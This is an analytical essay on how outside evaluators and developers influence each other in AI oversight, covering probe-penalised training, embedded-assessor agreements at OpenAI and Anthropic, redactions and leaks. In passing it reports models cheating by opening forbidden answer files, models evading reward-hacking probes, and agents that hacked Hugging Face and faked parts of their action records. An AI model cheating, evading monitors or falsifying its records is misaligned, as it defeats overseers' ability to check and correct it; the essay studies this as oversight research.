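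A developer can also build an inspector's measurement into training. On 5 November 2026 Goodfire, which makes tools for reading models' internals, published an experiment that did this with a probe. According to Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. When the researchers also penalised the models whenever the probe detected cheating, the cheating fell to nearly zero. The effect carried over to chess problems, where a model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for one trained with it.

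Training may teach a model to lower the probe's reading instead of behaving well. Suppose the reading runs from 0 to 1, and the reward is the chance of a correct answer minus half the reading. The figures below are invented.

| Behaviour | Chance of a correct answer | Probe's reading | Reward without the probe | Reward with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
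| Opens the file and the probe notices | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Opens the file and the probe misses it | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than cheating that the probe can detect. But cheating that the probe can't detect earns the most reward, so if the model happens to cheat that way, training will reinforce it. The inspector would then see a low reading and wrongly conclude that the cheating had stopped.

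The models in Goodfire's experiment mostly seem to have learned to solve the puzzles, but they were about 1/300th the size of frontier models. Booth reports that some researchers consider training on internal signals taboo because it can stop the probe from detecting a pattern. Thomas Fel, a co-author of Goodfire's paper, says that recalibrating the probe could make the pattern detectable again in their experiments, and that more sophisticated tools could help where recalibration failed.

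*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that in early experiments, models easily evaded simple probes as their responses grew longer during training. Some of those probes averaged over the whole response, so longer responses diluted the evidence. Ten suspicious tokens make up 10% of a 100-token response but only 1% of a 1,000-token one. The researchers switched to a design that picks out the suspicious passages and is less sensitive to length. This kind of evasion can happen without anyone intending it, since training may favour longer answers for other reasons.

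Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that as training by reward continues, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whoever grades them over users' instructions, or even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. This makes the problem more serious, because if an inspector's test supplied the grade, a model with this tendency might put the inspector's criterion ahead of its developer's wishes. The developer would keep the final say because it could stop using the test, but until then the inspector's choices would shape the weights.

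Inspectors can protect their tests by keeping some questions secret. If Larkspur's third version scores 1,010 on the original questions and 1,390 on new ones, the company has trained the assistant to pass the test without removing the preference. For the same reason, an inspector should not rely on a probe that the developer has used in training. Secrecy also limits the inspector's influence, because the developer has to aim for the general standard (brand names should not matter) and can't copy the inspector's particular version of it. Anthropic (2025) covered the broader issue in its own risk reporting, in a section on how early alignment evaluations had influenced training.

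### Goodfire at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI calls them embedded assessors, meaning outsiders who work inside the company with some of an employee's access. The first three will assess OpenAI's models or its tests and safeguards, while Goodfire's work is closer to engineering. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Goodfire's plan to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment", and calls the details of its assessment the vaguest of the four.

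OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The first people to hear about a fault will therefore be those who can retrain the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since reporting to a client doesn't by itself make the client answer to anyone else. Yet Goodfire may have more influence over OpenAI's models than an inspector who publishes a critical report after the models are finished.

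*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, models how someone without the right to decide can end up deciding. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In the model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects, some of them very bad, and each can put effort into learning which is which. If the boss learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she won't risk choosing at random, so she approves an informed subordinate's proposal if their interests are similar enough to make it better than doing nothing.

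If the boss learns what she needs with probability E and the subordinate independently does so with probability e, the subordinate effectively decides (1 − E) × e of the time. Suppose OpenAI's researchers can identify the cause of a strange behaviour 20% of the time and Goodfire can do so 70% of the time. Goodfire's diagnosis would then determine the fix in 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of cases. If OpenAI's researchers found the cause 60% of the time instead, Goodfire's share would fall to 28%, even though OpenAI's right to refuse would be the same.

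In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss may be content to leave some proposals unchecked. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so a boss who checks everything may get fewer good proposals. OpenAI's researchers also have limited time. If Goodfire's early suggestions work, the researchers may start accepting later ones with less scrutiny.

There is some evidence that Goodfire knows things OpenAI needs. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to the company several times in the summer of 2026 while staff were trying to understand why OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire discussed an earlier failure, an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT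 flatter its users excessively. It wrote that OpenAI's training and testing had given OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model. Goodfire rents out tools that promise such insight, so it isn't a neutral source.

OpenAI can limit Goodfire's real authority by checking its advice. If Goodfire says a certain set of training examples is making a model deceptive, OpenAI can train one copy with those examples and one without, then compare the results. But such checks take time and computing power, and OpenAI may skip them when a fix sounds plausible and a release is near.

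Under the working test for command, Goodfire is only steering OpenAI, because OpenAI can reject a suggestion without any penalty from Goodfire. But the test concerns what happens after a refusal, and OpenAI may rarely refuse advice it can't easily evaluate. The third premise therefore holds only for formal authority. An outsider who can't change a model's weights may still have real authority over how the model changes, as long as the developer relies on its judgement.

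### How the choice of report affects a decision

An inspector can also influence a developer that fully understands the situation. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with an example about a prosecutor and a judge. The same figures apply to an inspector and a developer's board.

Suppose 30 of every 100 models like the one under review are unsafe, and the board halts a release if it thinks the chance that the model is unsafe is at least 50%. Without an inspection, the board releases every model, because 30% is below its threshold. If an inspector could identify the unsafe models and reported exactly what they found, the board would halt those 30 releases.

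This inspector wants more halts and must follow a reporting rule that the board knows. The inspector raises the alarm for all 30 unsafe models and for 3/7 of the 70 safe ones, which is another 30. When the board hears an alarm, it can work out that the chance the model is unsafe is exactly 50%, so it halts the release. The inspector has doubled the halts from 30 to 60 without misleading anyone about what an alarm means.

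In practice, such a rule could look like ordinary caution. An inspector might raise the alarm whenever a warning score passes a low threshold, which would catch every unsafe model along with many safe ones. The rule works only if the inspector is bound to it. If the inspector could raise the alarm at will, and the board knew that they always wanted a halt, the board would learn nothing from an alarm and would release every model.

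A developer can use the same method to get more releases. Suppose 60 of every 100 models are unsafe, so without an audit the board would halt them all. The managers design an audit that clears all 40 safe models and just under 40 of the 60 unsafe ones. Slightly under half of the cleared models are unsafe, so the board releases all of them, nearly 80 in total. If the board knew which models were safe, it would release only those 40.

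| What the board sees | Releases halted when 30% are unsafe and the inspector wants halts | Models released when 60% are unsafe and the developer wants releases |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0% | 0% |
| The full evidence | 30% | 40% |
| A report designed to persuade | 60% | almost 80% |

Publishing the full evidence removes both gains. If the board can see why the inspector raised each alarm, it can halt the 30 unsafe models without halting the 30 safe ones. If it sees everything the auditors learned about the cleared models, it releases the 40 safe ones and halts the rest.

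This works only if someone has collected the evidence. A developer could choose a test so weak that it detects only a third of unsafe models. Publishing every result would not help the board, because the results would not distinguish the unsafe models that passed from the safe ones. The developer would keep its gain until someone else had a say in designing the audit. Real evidence also rarely settles whether a model is safe, and a board may not understand it. Even so, a board that sees the warning score, and not just whether it set off an alarm, can set its own threshold instead of accepting the inspector's.

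The inspector in this example is steering, since the board could ignore an alarm without penalty from the inspector. If a law stopped a release after every alarm, the developer could no longer refuse, and an inspector who could set the threshold would have command over releases.

### True findings, and defects without remedies

Someone who favours read-only oversight could reply that the purpose of accountability is for developers to change course when they learn true facts, so influence through findings doesn't threaten their freedom. CAISI's work with OpenAI supports this reply. OpenAI had dismissed two flaws, then fixed them when it learned that attackers could exploit them, and it would be odd to call that a loss of control.

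The reply is less convincing when the inspector selects or compresses the facts. In the persuasion example, every alarm follows the published rule, but half of the halted models are safe. A developer can ask whether it would have made the same decision after seeing all the evidence. If not, its decision depended on the inspector's choice of what to report.

Inspectors could also have a rule to report defects but not propose remedies. The Larkspur inspector would report the count of 1,400 and leave Larkspur to decide whether to retrain the model, change the prompt or defend the result. Inspectors would then not have to judge their own repairs at the next test. Similarly, since 2002, US law has barred auditors of public companies from designing their clients' financial information systems.

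A precise description of a defect may leave only one sensible remedy. If the inspector reports that a line in the system prompt causes the preference, Larkspur hardly needs to be told to delete it. Casper and colleagues count more targeted fixes among the benefits of access to a model's internals. But the better inspectors can see inside a model, the harder it is to separate their findings from advice.

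Goodfire's work on Olmo, an open model from the research institute Ai2, illustrates this. Ai2 explains that one stage of training used pairs of responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. This stage improved the model's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged the model from answering. The obvious fixes are to remove those pairs or swap their labels. Goodfire went further and tested whether targeted changes could reduce the harm without losing the other improvements.

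The same method revealed changes that nobody had thought to look for. For example, Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the nearby fish. People with different tastes could disagree about whether this is a defect. An inspector who finds hundreds of such changes has to decide which to report, and the developer will probably spend its time on those. Banning inspectors from suggesting remedies would not reduce this influence over the developer's priorities, but publishing the whole list would help reduce it.

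Applying the rule strictly would also suppress useful judgements. Apollo's advice not to deploy the early version of Claude Opus 4 went beyond describing a defect, but it showed how serious Apollo considered the problem. And if inspectors withheld what they knew about causes, developers might train away the symptoms and leave a model that had only learned to pass the test.

The rule matters most when the inspector's approval has consequences, as with the certificate that Larkspur needed to sell to public agencies. If Goodfire suggests a repair to OpenAI, OpenAI can try it on a copy of the model and decline to adopt it. There is little reason to forbid Goodfire from proposing repairs, but someone else should test whether they worked.

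## Bargaining over access, scope and publication

An inspector usually can't report on a closed model until the developer grants access. Larkspur could influence its inspector's report by deciding which records to hand over, how long the inspector may stay and what the inspector may publish. The inspector has bargaining power too, because customers will trust an outsider's favourable report more than Larkspur's own assurances. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated several arrangements of this kind, and many of the terms are public.

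### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled items on a list METR had recently published of what such an investigation should cover. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The question was reasonable because roughly a third of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, but the answer was also likely to shift some blame from the models to the test.

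The agreement left out other items on METR's list. The researchers could not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were also out of scope.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The three researchers could read what these agents had done, but they couldn't query the model to see how it behaved under other conditions. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't query it either. The three also had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems themselves.

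OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the visit. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know what was missing. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if their report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the full data would take too long to assemble, and invited them back for two more days.

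In their next draft, the researchers warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share at about 30%, and invited the researchers back a third time to study a much larger set. The final set covered slightly over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board from 7 to 13 July. The researchers learned only on this last visit that some agents had successfully faked parts of the record of their actions, which happened in about 7% of the transcripts.

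The researchers could not force OpenAI to hand over the missing transcripts, but they could publish that transcripts were missing. That probably gave OpenAI a reason to supply them, although the company was still running its own investigation and might have shared them anyway.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on wording to describe the redactions, and the report states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. OpenAI could benefit from the researchers' caution without threatening anyone. According to Reuters, they said that their decisions in drafting and redacting the report reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

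OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside researchers had neither seen it beforehand nor agreed to check its claims. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The complaint is fair about the scope but less fair about the data, which improved a great deal between the first visit and the last.

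METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for their test of OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. CNA reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

### METR's report on Anthropic

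From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic showed METR measurements from several stages of training, the amount of computing power devoted to each stage, test results for unreleased models and its forecasts for future ones. METR also interviewed staff.

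In its report, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

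According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

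Access to internal data raised METR's estimate above the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier, because it let METR include newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which finished training between July and October. An outsider who could test only the public models would have missed the most recent part of the trend.

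The public could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, say that redactions had affected the report, and include a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

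Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

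That argument is plausible, but it would justify withholding almost any strong evidence about how AI speeds up research. It is also a stronger reason not to publish the evidence than not to let outsiders check it. Anthropic could show the unredacted report to a second evaluator or a government body without giving competitors the roadmap.

The missing evidence matters for policy as well as science. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down. He also quotes Cotra, who thought, based on the report, that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Someone who disagreed with her would want to examine the redacted analysis.

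The developer could remove any non-public information from both this report and the Hugging Face one, so the wording of the redaction clause does not explain why this report lost so much more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a broad clause lets the developer see what the evaluator found before deciding how much the public learns.

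### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to bring outside evaluators into the company. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

In private, the companies at first sought more restrictive terms. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

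Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

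These replies don't rule out a good deal of control by developers. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If such a contract treats everything an evaluator sees inside the company as confidential, the developer's right to withhold consent is almost the same as a right to approve the report.

By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had eased, and a week later it announced a three-tier system, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports and they can publicly challenge the redactions. The third tier adds access similar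 to an employee's.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. These terms are a major change from those of the November report, which METR published later but produced in an earlier, separate project.

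SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the first tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights after the review. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval for its current report and may also want the extra access and rights. Anthropic may have a good reason to start new evaluators with limited access, but this arrangement gives them an incentive not to annoy the company.

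### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November vary widely. Apollo Research sent a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

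Apollo's terms are stricter about what it learns from employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in June. Apollo can report this if it can verify it independently, perhaps from the system's records. Otherwise it needs OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block some of the evidence about itself.

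METR's first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning (training by reward). METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depended on further agreement about its scope.

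Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan another eight weeks or so of work, with broader access, in early 2027. Goodfire, whose findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, announced only that it would have "deep access" to models and systems.

Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.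 Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual members of the evaluators' teams.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

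OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's answer explains why it might start with pilots, but not why it promised employee-like access two months earlier. An OpenAI employee who could speak only to listed colleagues and couldn't read Slack would find it hard to do their job. The agreements still improve on testing a finished model from outside, because Apollo and METR can examine checkpoints and training records. Their main weakness compared with Anthropic's terms for METR is that the evaluators have to know what to ask for.

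### The terms side by side

The first table compares access, and "unreported" marks terms missing from the accounts above. METR's payment policy covers its work at both companies.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can read | Whom they can speak to | Duration | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Researchers, on request; nine in depth | Six days on site | None; free use of a model for analysis |
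| METR's November report on Anthropic | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models | Relevant staff, in interviews | 12 August to 29 October | None |
| METR in Anthropic's third tier | Roughly what risk assessment staff can read, with exceptions | Staff, with Anthropic's encouragement | Unreported | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Approved staff; others with OpenAI's involvement | Four months | Unreported |
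| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Unreported | Unreported | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Approved researchers | Six weeks | Unreported |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals and training runs | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |

The second table covers publication. Its last row relies on OpenAI's general statement to Reuters in October because the terms for METR and Goodfire are not public in the same detail.

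| Arrangement | Who approves publication | What the developer may redact | Whether evaluators may disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Evaluators, after OpenAI's review | Any non-public information except general scope and terms | Yes, mostly in agreed wording |
| OpenAI monitoring test | Both sides agreed to publish only a summary | Sensitive information | No |
| METR's November report on Anthropic | METR, for its overall conclusions | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |
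| Anthropic's first tier | Anthropic | Unreported | Unreported |
| Anthropic's second tier | Evaluator | Unreported | Yes, and may challenge them |
| Anthropic's third tier | METR | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and may challenge them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo; statements by employees need confirmation | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including their effect on conclusions |
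| Transluce at OpenAI | Unreported | Results about internal-only models | Unreported |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI says it does not seek approval of the full text | Confidential information | Yes, if major |

### Money and dependence

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that it is funded by donations, and METR reported in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept model access and free use from developers, and it uses some of this for its own research and engineering. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood used about $400,000 in OpenAI computing credits. That is about 0.6% of $71 million, so losing such credits would hardly threaten METR's survival.

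Losing access would matter much more. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, and those of Claude and GPT models as partnerships. METR didn't need permission to evaluate the DeepSeek and Qwen models because their weights are public. To evaluate a closed model, even an evaluator funded entirely by donations needs the developer's permission.

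Commercial evaluators may have other ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic said in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting group Accenture. A consultancy that helps clients adopt AI may want good relations with the companies whose models those clients use, even if nobody at Faculty consciously lets this affect a report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Publishing the fees and any other business between the parties would help people decide whether to trust a report.

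Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it, which is some evidence that it values its independence. But an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

These conflicts begin with the choice of evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own, and the White House accord does not specify how the reviews should work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up in return for privileged access. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

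### What the developer can withhold

A developer's strongest influence over an inspector is the power to decide whether to invite them back. Suppose Larkspur's inspector can describe the headphone preference plainly or mildly. On the inspector's own scale of public benefit, plain wording is worth 3 points more than mild wording, and another visit to Larkspur is worth 10. If plain wording lowers the chance of another visit from 90% to 50%, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10, or 4 points, which outweighs the 3 points gained. A conscientious inspector might therefore choose the mild wording, even though nobody is paying them and Larkspur has made no threat.

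If Larkspur had already committed to a second visit, the inspector would lose nothing by writing plainly. Short pilots with a possible extension give the inspector a reason to soften the wording, and both Transluce's intended follow-up and METR's second assessment at OpenAI depend on future agreement. Working with several developers also protects an evaluator, because it can lose access to one and still work with the others. The proposed ban on working at two companies at once might prevent some leaks, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on its current host.

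The test that separates steering from command also applies to the developer's influence over an evaluator. If an evaluator loses access because it refuses to soften a report, it suffers a consequence beyond the facts becoming known, so the developer has some command over it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has threatened this, but the Hugging Face researchers' worry about deterring invitations shows how similar pressure can work without a threat.

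Developers can also narrow the scope so that evaluators never examine certain areas. This is often safer for developers than redacting a finding, because a redaction implies that the evaluator found something. The best protection against this is a right to publish the questions the developer refused, as METR did after the Hugging Face investigation. Broad access also helps, because an evaluator who can explore internal systems may find a problem that no one thought to include in the agreement.

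Edits are harder for outsiders to notice than redactions, because a change of emphasis leaves no visible mark. In May, METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version of its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could see how METR's assessment had changed and decide whether the changes were justified. Evaluators could do this routinely where confidentiality allows.

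### What the evaluator can withhold

An evaluator can decline to take part, which gives it leverage if the developer wants that organisation's credibility and has few alternatives. OpenAI had good reason to want credible evaluators in November, because California had just sued it over what the state called a loss of control of its models, according to ITPro. But refusal works only if other evaluators don't accept the terms instead. The open letter was partly an attempt to solve this, because a developer can't easily find an evaluator who will accept less if they all insist on the same minimum.

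Refusal also has a downside for the public. Had METR and Redwood rejected OpenAI's first offer of two days and 80 transcripts, they would have kept their principles but might never have gained access to the 1,300 transcripts. Accepting poor terms can be sensible if the evaluator can describe them publicly and has a realistic chance of improving them. The case for accepting is much weaker when the developer can hide both the limits and the redactions.

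Publishing the limits a developer imposes is an evaluator's most useful form of leverage, and it seems to have worked in the Hugging Face investigation. By the working test it is only steering, because the only consequence for the developer is that people learn what it withheld. Three kinds of term weaken this leverage: secrecy about redactions, as in the monitoring test; a developer's right to approve the report, as in Anthropic's first tier; and broad confidentiality clauses that cover the terms themselves. Anthropic's third tier protects it best, because METR can publicly argue that a particular redaction was unjustified.

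An evaluator might also delay a favourable report. Suppose Larkspur's new assistant is due to go on sale in two weeks, and each week of delay would cost the company $1 million. Waiting is good practice if the inspector hasn't seen enough evidence to clear the assistant. But if the inspector has finished a favourable report and withholds it until Larkspur changes the system prompt, Larkspur loses money by refusing, and the inspector has gained some control over the model.

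In November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have been sensitive to the timing of publication, but there is no evidence that METR used this to win concessions. Developers can weaken an evaluator's leverage over timing by publishing their own account, as OpenAI did in August. In October, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication of assessments, to stop them from delaying bad news. A fixed publication date that binds both sides would also make it harder for an evaluator to delay good news.

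## Leaks of models, secrets and findings

Developers restrict what evaluators can see and publish partly because they fear leaks. Who gains power from a leak depends largely on what leaks. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run and change a copy. A rival that learns a trade secret can improve its own model. Someone who reveals a damaging finding, or threatens to, can press the developer for a decision without following the procedure both sides agreed to.

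### Weights

In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta did not restrict access to the underlying software and model, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. People who downloaded the weights could fine-tune them for any purpose, and Meta could not recall the leaked copies.

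An overseer who is allowed to take a model's weights away can change their own copy, though not the model the company is serving to users. If the Larkspur inspector took the assistant's weights home, they would have a copy that Larkspur couldn't correct or switch off, and they could offer it to the public.

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means the access is a main mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps significantly, and a dash means they consider the risk not applicable.

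| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | medium | high | medium |
| Rebuilding the model from knowledge of how it works | low | medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | high |
| Getting past safety controls | high | medium | high |
| Using the model to cause harm | medium | medium | high |
| Accidental exposure | low | high | medium |
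| Stolen login details | medium | medium | medium |
| Access that outlasts its permission | medium | – | high |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to internals carries the highest risk, because an attacker could use it to tamper directly with the model's behaviour. Their ratings draw on workshops, published research and reported incidents, and they call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project.

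Two of the dashes in the table's reading column understate the risk. The paper's example of tampering is WormGPT, a criminal tool whose maker claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, a model anyone can download. The maker needed only a copy of the model, not write access to somebody's service. Closing an inspector's account ends access to the developer's servers, but the inspector keeps any file already copied. Reading weights on the developer's machines is much safer than receiving a copy, and the table doesn't separate the two.

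### Access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic thought its Claude Mythos model could enable dangerous cyberattacks, so in 2026 it offered a preview to only about forty organisations. Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private Discord channel gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, says the group used the login details of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic.

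Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI* reports that the group found the model by guessing its online location from the way Anthropic had stored earlier models. Some of those details came out in a data breach at another company, which Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* identifies as the recruitment firm Mercor. Bloomberg's unnamed source claimed to have permission, through contract work, to use Anthropic's technology for evaluating models. If so, the group gained access in much the same way as a legitimate evaluator would.

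Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. None of these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could end the access by cancelling the login. But if the group had already used Mythos to find flaws in a bank's software, it would still have known about them after losing access.

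### Trade secrets

A rival can benefit from knowing how a developer trains its models, even without seeing the weights. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as high for access to training data, which can reveal the developer's methods. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage, alleging that he stole information about the data centres where Google trains its AI. Querying carries some risk too. OpenAI said in the same year that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on the answers to large numbers of queries, a method called distillation.

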